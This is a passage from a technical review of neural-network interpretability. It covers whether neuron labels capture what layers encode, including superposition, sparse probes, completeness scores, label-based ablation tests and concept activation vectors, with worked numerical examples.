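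That is an average over many tokens, and it could hide serious damage to a few. If the loss started at 2 per token (in natural-log units), the rise would be 0.058. This would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6% if it were spread evenly, but if it all fell on one token in a hundred, it would divide those tokens' probabilities by about 330. An auditor interested in rare behaviour would want to see the whole distribution of loss changes across tokens.

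The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove anything from it. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, it found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the 2.9% rise.

Dense models, which use every neuron on every token, had to keep a larger share of their neurons to stay within the same limit on loss, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective. But when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity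 in those models came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

### Whether the results conflict

Weak activations account for most of a neuron's impact in ResNet-50, but removing most of a language model's weak activations has little effect. These findings can both be true, partly because the two studies define "weak" differently. Oikarinen and Weng compared one neuron's activations across inputs, whereas Tigges and colleagues compared many neurons on one token. Suppose neuron A's activations range from 0 to 10 and neuron B's from 0 to 1. On a token where A is at 2 and B is at 1, Tigges and colleagues' rule would keep A, which is near the bottom of its range, and remove B, which is at its maximum.

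The studies also total the effects of silencing a neuron differently. Top Impact counts changes in loss regardless of sign, so if silencing a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on one picture and lowers it by 0.1 on another, both changes count as impact even though the average loss stays the same. Top Impact is also a share of a neuron's total effect, and weak activations can account for most of that effect even when it is tiny.

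Another difference is that Oikarinen and Weng silenced neurons one at a time, while Tigges and colleagues silenced thousands together. The separate effects of neurons need not add up to their combined effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this in three small language models by choosing groups of 12 neurons and trying all 4,096 subsets of each group. For each subset, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a related question and measured the shift in the answer. On average, a subset shifted the answer by about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. But Yavuz chose neurons with strong effects, so the experiment doesn't show how thousands of weak activations combine.

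Both studies replaced activations with zero, which can give misleading results. In another experiment, Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. A similar effect may inflate the share of weak activations in ResNet-50, especially in the first layer, where the impact is spread almost evenly over the pictures, as it would be for a neuron that supplies a constant.

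Tigges and colleagues also compared each neuron's influence at different levels of its own activation, and found that it exerts most of its downstream influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. At most 6% of the activations therefore account for most of the influence. This is harder to reconcile with the result for ResNet-50, where the top 10% accounted for 31%. The networks may really differ. But Oikarinen and Weng averaged each neuron's activation over the whole picture, so a strong response to one small object among many could end up in the middle of the ranking.

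To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run both kinds of ablation on the same neurons. For each neuron in the language model, they could replace the activations between its own 3rd and 97th percentiles with the average of that range, which leaves any constant signal in place. They would do this for one neuron at a time and then for all neurons at once, recording the change in loss on every token. If the joint replacement leaves nearly every token's loss unchanged, a label for the strong activations leaves out little. If the single replacements are harmless but the joint one is not, the weak activations carry information spread over many neurons, and no list of single-neuron labels is likely to describe it. Repeating the experiment in ResNet-50 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the methods.

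### Finding a neuron's modes

A neuron's strong activations can also have more than one meaning. Tigges and colleagues look for these meanings by comparing the circuits around a neuron rather than judging whether the texts that activate it seem similar. In each text, they trace which upstream neurons drove the activation and which downstream neurons used the result. This small piece of the network, a subcircuit, indicates what the neuron was doing in that text. They then cluster the subcircuits from different texts and call each cluster a mode.

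A mode groups texts in which the neuron does the same job, even if they have nothing visible in common. Texts that share a word can therefore belong to different modes. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of the causal effect. The study concentrates on strong activations, so it could miss a second job that appears only at weak ones, such as neuron 136's response to dogs.

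AI research agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the team tested in three ways. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This contrast is fairly easy. Random text seldom includes a tornado, and it rarely mentions Colorado, so the test can't separate a neuron for Colorado from one for American states. Rare firings also cause the same problem as rare concepts did in the crowd ratings. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, only 16% of the judge's positive answers will be right.

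In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these simulated activations into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. That is far better than the 0.07 for weighted sums in ResNet-50, but the 0.07 covers random pictures from the whole activation range and is not scaled to the best achievable result. The difference is therefore weak evidence about whether language-model neurons are easier to describe.

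For the third test, the agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description captures something the neuron responds to but, like the tests on generated pictures, it can't show that the description is complete.

### What the 90% estimate counts

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. A neuron with two related jobs isn't an arbitrary mixture, so it would count toward the 97% but not the 90%.

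Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the numbers, mainly because they depend on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the era. As in these cases, including weaker activations tends to add related meanings without making the neuron incoherent.

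How researchers choose a threshold also matters. They can take a neuron's top percentiles, or everything above some fraction of its strongest activation. For example, if a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 100,000 and 1 on one token in 20, the top 1% of its activations are almost all 1s, while those above half its maximum are all 10s. If the 10s and the 1s come from different kinds of text, the two rules will lead to different labels. Cammarata is inclined to trust each neuron's natural range and somewhat opposes a standard threshold for all neurons.

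A faulty tool can also make a neuron appear to have meanings it doesn't have. One of Cammarata's tools used only the words before each activation to interpret a neuron. It listed unrelated meanings for the Titanic neuron, but those activations often came just before the word "boat".

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that already detects one thing comes to detect related things as well. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps. This explanation is somewhat reassuring about how networks learn, but even a sensible step adds an input that a label has to mention, so a short label may still be incomplete.

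Counting neurons also gives each one the same weight, which can mislead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows why in sparse autoencoders, whose features were supposed to have single meanings. The dictionaries contained 4,000 to 128,000 features, but the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. If neurons follow the same pattern, the 10% of poles outside Cammarata's main group could supply much more than 10% of the total activation. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate.

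### What counts as one meaning

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description captures its behaviour;
- it plays one causal role in the computation;
- nobody can split it into smaller components.

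A unit can pass one of these criteria and fail another. The Llama neuron that adds "John" fails the first, because password cracking and scripture have little in common, but it may well pass the fourth, because it adds the same name in both cases. It therefore has two meanings if we count kinds of input but only one if we count effects. This helps explain why Shone and Dunlap, who looked at what neurons add to the output, found two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, even though researchers have long observed neurons that fire on unrelated inputs.

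*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit has a single meaning if it meets only two conditions: it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The paper treats the other criteria as inconclusive evidence or as properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. This definition favours the subcircuit method of Tigges and colleagues over inspecting lists of top examples, but the researcher must still choose the level of detail.

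Neuron 136 shows why that choice matters. It may have learned snow and dogs together because photographs of sled dogs contain both. "Snow, skiing and sled dogs" could be one adequate meaning if the goal is to explain why the network recognises winter scenes. But if the goal is to explain why it confuses two breeds of dog, it would be better to split the neuron's activation range, because only the lower part is relevant.

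### Giving one neuron several labels

Several methods avoid forcing one label onto each neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of language-model agents. The first reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a broad description that keeps every plausible cue. The second splits this description into single conditions, each of which could turn out to be false. The third groups similar conditions, using vectors that represent their wording, so one neuron might have separate groups for causes and for uses of prepositions. The last agent rewrites each group's description, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text, and tries again using the earlier scores. The scores improve little after about five rounds.

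The rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. The number of meanings per neuron averaged about five in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. NeuronScope counts groups of phrases without weighing how much each contributes to the network's output, so a meaning behind a few strong activations counts as much as one behind nearly all of them. The counts therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding that most neurons have one dominant mode. Liu and colleagues also fix the groups before the rewriting begins, so the better scores support the descriptions but not the number of groups. Because the process starts from strong activations, it would probably still miss neuron 136's response to dogs.

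Another method, from *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), gives each concept its own interval of a neuron's activations. Its "neurons" are the individual numbers in a layer's hidden-state vector, not MLP neurons, and its concepts are the classes of labelled datasets, such as categories of news. For each class, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve. The method assigns the class the interval within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 98.76% of the curve. The intervals of two classes with the same spread therefore overlap unless their means are more than five standard deviations apart.

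That is a demanding condition, and many intervals overlap. In GPT-2, unit 480 had partly separate ranges for four categories of news, but the ranges of unit 675 overlapped completely, so the strength of its activation reveals almost nothing about the category. The method worked better for removing a concept from the network. When Haider and colleagues silenced units only within the target class's interval, they damaged the other classes by up to 25 percentage points less than when they silenced the same units entirely. But they intervened on 30% to 50% of a layer's units at a time, so this is evidence for the intervals as a group, not for any single interval.

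The clustered formulas of La Rosa and colleagues also split a neuron's activation range, using five clusters and about 15 concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng object that this is hard to understand, and they prefer a weighted sum because it covers the range with fewer terms. But a weighted sum predicts that the effects of two concepts in one picture add together. If a neuron fires for snow or for dogs but no more strongly for both, an "or" formula would describe it better.

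### Sampling for second meanings

A method can only find meanings that occur in the examples it examines, however many labels it allows. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will usually miss both, just as it missed "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example. Zhang and Wang therefore argue that a test should check whether an explanation can distinguish high activations from low ones.

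Sampling from the neuron's firings makes a second meaning much easier to find. If that meaning accounts for 5% of firings, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), but a sample of 60 will miss it only 5% of the time. In general, about $3/s$ firings give a 95% chance of finding a meaning with share $s$. The sample should include that many firings from each of several activation bands, because a meaning that is common among weak activations may never appear among strong ones.

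A larger sample doesn't help if the second meaning never occurs in the collection. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's two studies, points out that interpretability is supposed to explain surprising behaviour, which ordinary text may not provoke. It proposes trying the methods on strings of random words, system prompts, jailbreaks, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave strangely), and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

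## Measuring which concepts the labels miss

Concept coverage is the share of a layer's encoded concepts that a set of labels names. If $E$ is the set of concepts that the layer encodes and $N$ the set that the labels name,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

Tests of fit show whether the names in $N$ are right, but they don't measure the size of $E$, and nobody has a full list of the concepts a layer encodes. Because of superposition, $E$ can contain more concepts than the layer has neurons.

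### Five concepts in two neurons

A layer with two neurons that can both take negative values could encode five concepts as directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

| Concept present | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| date | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| tennis | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| chess | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| recipe | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

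Neuron 1 is highest on French text and lowest on tennis and chess, which tie. Neuron 2 is highest on dates and lowest on recipes. Someone who looks at both extremes of each neuron will probably label them "French", "games", "dates" and "recipes". All four labels correctly describe the inputs at their extremes, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the layer distinguishes tennis from chess. Two neurons have only four extremes, so five concepts can't each have their own.

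A neuron in the next layer can still tell tennis from chess. To detect chess, it multiplies the two activations by the numbers in the chess row and adds the results:

$$s = -0.81\,a_1 - 0.59\,a_2 .$$

Chess gives 1, tennis and recipes give 0.31, and French text and dates give −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out only chess. The same method works for the other four concepts, using a separate row for each.

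This depends on the concepts occurring one at a time. If a text contains both a date and a recipe, the activations add up to 0.62 and 0. The readouts for dates and recipes are then only 0.19 each, while the readout for French is 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the date and the recipe and report French, which the text doesn't contain. Researchers call this interference.

A weighted-sum label, like those of Oikarinen and Weng, could list all five concepts for each neuron. But in a large layer, each neuron might carry small contributions from thousands of concepts, and a label short enough to read would have to omit most of them.

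### When a network stores more concepts than neurons

The pentagon comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress $n$ numbers, each standing for the strength of one concept, into $m$ numbers and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept. With five equally important concepts, two dimensions, and each concept present on 5% of inputs, the network arranged the concepts' directions in a regular pentagon. When the concepts differed in importance and were present on nearly every input, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.

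The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts are sparse. If each of the five concepts appears in 5% of inputs, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more, and nine out of ten inputs that contain any concept contain exactly one. If each concept appeared in half of the inputs, 81% of inputs would contain at least two.

The interference also has to be tolerable. When one concept is present, the ReLU sets the negative readouts (−0.81) to zero, so they add no error, and a small negative bias $b$ can remove the positive ones (0.31). A purely linear network can't remove interference this way, and Elhage and colleagues explain that it never gains from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

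As the concepts became sparser, the network first stored them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. If such a pair lined up with a neuron, labelling both of the neuron's poles would describe the pair completely. The pentagon holds five concepts in two dimensions, so labelling both poles of two neurons would give only four labels for five concepts.

A layer with $d$ neurons has room for at most $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but Chan notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. By a standard argument, at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions can be chosen so that no two overlap by more than $\varepsilon$. For 10,000 neurons and a maximum overlap of 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions.

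Far fewer concepts can be present at once. Random directions in such a layer typically overlap by about 0.01, so $k$ concepts at full strength produce interference of about $0.01\sqrt{k}$. With 100 concepts the interference is 0.1, but with 2,500 it is 0.5, enough to cause frequent errors at the threshold used above.

In the first toy network, nothing ties a concept to a single unit, because no nonlinearity acts on $h$. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, and in those the concepts tended to line up with neurons. Dense concepts had their own neurons, and as the concepts became sparser, more neurons responded to several. In a network that computed the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons, many neurons had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations would omit the concepts with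 smaller weights.

These results show what a network can do, but they don't measure how much a trained language model stores. Chan suspects that the toy model treats interference wrongly, because its training penalises even tiny amounts that a real network could ignore. Theorists have designed circuits that compute with overlapping concepts, but *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reports that little work has investigated whether networks learn such circuits in practice. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the gap in a real layer.

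### Comparing the best neuron with the whole layer

The most direct measurement starts from a fixed list of concepts. For each concept, researchers find the neuron that detects it best and train a probe to detect it from the whole layer. If the probe succeeds but even the best neuron does poorly, the layer encodes a concept that accurate labels for individual neurons would miss.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made this comparison in AlexNet using 1,189 concepts from Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection. For concepts with outlines, they first chose the channel whose mask best matched the outline. They then learned a weight $w_k$ for every channel $k$ and marked a pixel as containing the concept when

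$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k > T_k]\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[A_k > T_k]$ is 1 where the channel's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. In a second test, they only had to decide whether the picture contained the concept.

The combination of channels outlined concepts at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 76% in the fifth. It also did at least as well at detecting whether a concept appeared anywhere in the picture for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer. Even colours benefited from the combination, by up to a factor of four.

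The shares are less informative than they look, because a combination can always copy the best channel by giving the others a weight of zero, so with enough data it should never lose. Most of its losses were on rare concepts or very small objects. Of its 133 losses at detection in the fifth layer, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training pictures. The size of the advantage is better evidence. It was about two to four times in networks trained with labels and five to six times in those trained without them, so the same method of labelling neurons might miss more in a self-supervised network.

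When Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of channels, detection of most types of concept in the fifth layer stopped improving at around 50 channels, and detection of scenes at about 15. One channel in that layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. "Animal torso" may be a good label for it, but the layer would need other channels to distinguish a sheep from a horse.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Their $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$ it finds the best single neuron, and raising $k$ shows how many more are needed to detect the concept. They tested over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

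One concept was the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words apart. Three neurons in one layer fired on the phrase but mostly not when only one of its words was present. Each neuron also fired on many unrelated phrases, some more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons in this way because only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never interfere directly.

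Results like these can be used to estimate coverage for the chosen list. Suppose a probe reliably detects 150 of 200 concepts, single neurons match 60 of those 150, and the labels name 45 of those 60. Coverage is 45/150, or 30%. Better labelling could recover the 15 concepts that have a neuron but no label, while the 90 that no single neuron matches need a different kind of unit.

The estimate can be too low because a concept that needs several neurons isn't necessarily missing from the labels. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. The best single neuron would detect the concept poorly and a probe on all three would detect it well, even though the three labels together describe it. Before counting a concept as missing, a tester should check whether a simple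 combination of existing labels already expresses it.

The F1 score can also be too high. One neuron detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others came from section titles, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score. Comparison text matters in the same way for the probe. If the text consists of politicians' names and random words, a probe for "politician" might really detect "person".

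### Whether the named concepts are enough for the prediction

A list of concepts may be short and still include everything that matters for a particular task. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They split the network at one layer. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, $h$, turns those into a prediction. The concept scores $v_c(x)$ record how strongly each concept's direction is present. A small trained network $g$ converts the scores back into a full set of activations, and $h$ makes its prediction from these alone. With $f$ for the original network, $y$ for the correct answer and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

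$$\eta = \frac{\max_g P[h(g(v_c(x))) = y] - a_r}{P[f(x) = y] - a_r}.$$

For example, if the original network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time and the concepts alone give 70%, the score is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.75.$$

The concepts preserve three quarters of the network's advantage over guessing, but they may not be three quarters of the concepts in the layer, or even of those the network uses. Yeh and colleagues show why with a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, knowing all but one is no better than guessing, so the score is 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1.

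A set of concepts can also have a high completeness score while missing other concepts that the layer encodes. In a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%, compared with the network's 90%. The layer might also encode a film's genre or the length of the review, but leaving those out would hardly change the score, because four measures of sentiment are nearly enough for the task.

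Even for the prediction, the score has two weaknesses. The first is that it compares overall accuracy rather than individual answers. If the original network and the concept version each get 10% of reviews wrong, but different ones, the score is 1 even though they disagree on 20%. An auditor explaining the network's decisions should replace the correct answer $y$ with the network's own prediction. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) describes the score this way, as a measure of how far the concepts suffice to decode the model's output.

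The score also tests only the directions, not the words used to label them. One of the four film-review concepts had "movies", "like" and "see" among its most frequent words and is hard to name precisely. To test the labels, someone could judge which ones apply to each input without looking at the activations, then give those judgements to $g$ instead.

For one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the calculation needs no training. For inputs with the concept, the best guess is the network's more common prediction on those inputs, and the same rule applies to inputs without it. If the network predicts "yes" on 90% of inputs with the concept and 20% of inputs without it, the best guesses are "yes" and "no" respectively. When both kinds of input are equally common, these guesses match 85% of the network's predictions.

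### Keeping only the labelled neurons

Another approach, which avoids listing concepts, is to remove the unlabelled neurons and compare the model's outputs before and after to see how much of its behaviour survives. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, although they selected the neurons first and described them afterwards.

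They found groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million prompts. On new prompts, they kept one group in a set of layers and removed the other MLP neurons there, except for a few that matter on a large share of all prompts. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. They counted a group as explaining a set of layers if the divergence was at most 0.2 when they kept the group and at least 0.7 when they removed it, either alone or together with the layers' other contributions.

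One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only the group and four of the widely used neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of the new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of the prompts, they explained the contributions of at least twelve layers. The other layers and all of the attention mechanism kept working throughout, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the groups explain. Shilov and colleagues stress that their search may have missed groups, for example because the prompts contained too few cases or because the important neurons acted on earlier tokens, so the true percentage could be higher. The explained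 prompts were also mostly simple. A language model classified 31% of them as common phrases and only 3% as retrieval and computation.

Keeping a neuron preserves everything it transmits, including what its label omits. Both neurons in the pentagon layer have labels, so this test would remove neither and show no loss, even though the labels merge tennis and chess. To detect that omission, the tester has to replace the real activations with ones predicted from the labels.

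Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate it, in which only 32 of 32,768 units are active on each token. They wrote a label for every unit and had Llama 3 8B predict each unit's activation from its label and the text. They then ran the model using these predictions in place of the transcoder's real activations.

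The result was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero, mainly because of false alarms. Even if the predictions were right for 99% of inactive units, they would wrongly mark about 330 as active, ten times the number of units that really are. The actual accuracy on inactive units was around 80%, which means over 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling the predictions to match each unit's usual activity removed many false alarms, but it also silenced units that should have been active.

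The simulations by Tigges and colleagues worked much better, but they replaced one neuron at a time, and only where it fired strongly, so false positives from thousands of neurons couldn't accumulate. Paulo and Belrose's result shows that labels can look good individually but fail when used together. It doesn't show that labels can never replace activations, because the experiment used a small model, a fairly weak simulator and short labels.

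The two versions of the test work best as a pair. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the layer removed, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the loss in the test. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.9 when we keep only the labelled neurons, with their real activations, and 0.3 when we replace those activations with the ones predicted from the labels. The unlabelled neurons would then account for a loss of 0.1, and the information missing from the labels of the other neurons would account for 0.6. We couldn't tell from this split which concepts are missing.

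### Why no finite list is enough

If 300 concepts drawn at random from a list all turn out to have labels, an auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the concepts on the list lack labels. This bound doesn't apply to concepts outside the list, and people can always think of more, so checking even a long list can't rule out an unwanted concept.

Some concepts in a network may also have no familiar name. A commenter on Chan's post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example of an awkward category when probing for passive verbs. The neuron they found also fired on neighbouring prepositions and certain past participles.

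Missing concepts matter for safety because the most useful claims cover everything in a model. Elhage and colleagues hope that a way of listing all features would let researchers say that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. They add that researchers shouldn't look for the mere absence of a "deceptive behaviour" feature, since a model that understands the world needs to represent deception. It would be better to show that no such feature takes part in particular circuits, but that still requires a full list of features.

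Probes can also read information that the network doesn't use, as Lee and colleagues warn. For example, a scene classifier might encode how bright a photograph is without using brightness to choose a scene. A missing "brightness" label would then be a gap in an inventory of what the layer encodes, but not in an explanation of the classifier's decisions.

Limiting a probe to a few neurons makes the probe less likely to compute the concept itself, but doesn't show that the model uses those neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested some of these neurons by ablating them. Ablating one French neuron in the smallest Pythia model raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

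A linear probe can also miss information that is present in the layer. For example, if two neurons are each either on or off, no weighted sum with a single threshold can detect the concept "exactly one of them is on", but a small nonlinear network can. Fong and Vedaldi name the linearity of their own method as a limitation. A more powerful probe would find more, but it would also be more likely to compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the layer.

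Labels can also miss how directions relate to one another. A model could place the seven days of the week around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and find "three days later" by turning the vector 154 degrees. A linear readout could detect each day, and seven labels would name them all, but the labels would omit the circular order. There is some evidence for structures of this kind. Shilov and colleagues recount that Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers and also help to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups that repeat with different periods. In October 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also reported geometric structure behind a language model's performance on a counting task.

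### Cammarata's reply

Cammarata argues that researchers came to believe in superposition partly because of a mistake. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read. This became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation and composition. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

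If that is correct, the circuit is no longer evidence that image networks hide concepts among unrelated neurons. The criticism also sets a sensible standard, that a claim of superposition should identify a later part of the network that uses the combination. The "social security" example doesn't fully meet this standard, because Gurnee and colleagues added up the three activations themselves, which doesn't show that a later part of the model does the same.

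The reply doesn't affect the toy networks, where the five directions are visible in the weights. More importantly, labels can miss concepts without superposition, as they did with the two "years" neurons that encoded tense. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison doesn't depend on superposition either, since it only tests whether several channels detect a concept better than one.

Cammarata's account suggests one way the labels of readable neurons could miss a concept. In smaller versions of InceptionV1, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific kinds. "Car" is an accurate label for the broad neuron, but the small network might still distinguish a taxi from a van through slight differences across several neurons. Only a test on the whole layer would reveal that distinction.

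Cammarata reports that improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison of single neurons with probes would be worth repeating on this network. If the best single neurons nearly match the probes, the changes that made neurons readable also helped the labels cover more of what the layer encodes. The labels still miss much of it if the probes do much better, even though they have become easier to write.

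## Choosing units larger than a neuron

When a probe on a whole layer detects a concept that no single neuron detects well, the simplest remedy is to label the probe's direction instead of a neuron. For example, no neuron in the pentagon layer represented chess, but a probe with weights −0.81 and −0.59 detected it. Other replacements for neurons differ mainly in where the concepts come from. A second network can learn them from the activations, or a language model can describe them in words. Researchers can also build a network whose decisions must pass through concepts that people have named.

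### Directions trained from examples

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents a concept a researcher chose in advance. To make one for "striped", the researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the layer's activations on both sets, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the vector $v_C$.

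So far this is just a probe. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Google researchers introduced in 2018, also estimates whether the direction matters to a particular class, such as "zebra". Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations on picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

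$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C ,$$

which is how fast the score rises as the activations move a small step along $v_C$. The TCAV score is the share of the pictures $X_k$ of that class for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. To check whether the score could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the training with other random pictures and compares the resulting scores with those for directions that separate one random set from another.

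The TCAV score counts only signs, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Also, the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose that stripes raise neuron 1, while brightness raises neurons 1 and 2 equally. Subtracting the second activation from the first detects stripes best because it cancels the brightness, so the CAV is (0.71, −0.71). Suppose also that the score for some class depends only on neuron 2, with gradient (0, 1). Adding stripes to a picture would leave this class score unchanged, because stripes don't affect neuron 2. Yet the sensitivity is −0.71 on every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, which looks like strong evidence that stripes lower the class score. Adding stripes to real pictures and measuring the class score would reveal the mistake.

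CAVs are useful when an auditor already knows which concepts to look for. They can't reveal a concept that nobody collected examples of. Also, if most of the striped pictures show zebras on grassland, the CAV for stripes may partly detect grass.

### Features that a second network learns

A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of concepts. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $a$ of feature activations, and a decoder, which turns $a$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*,

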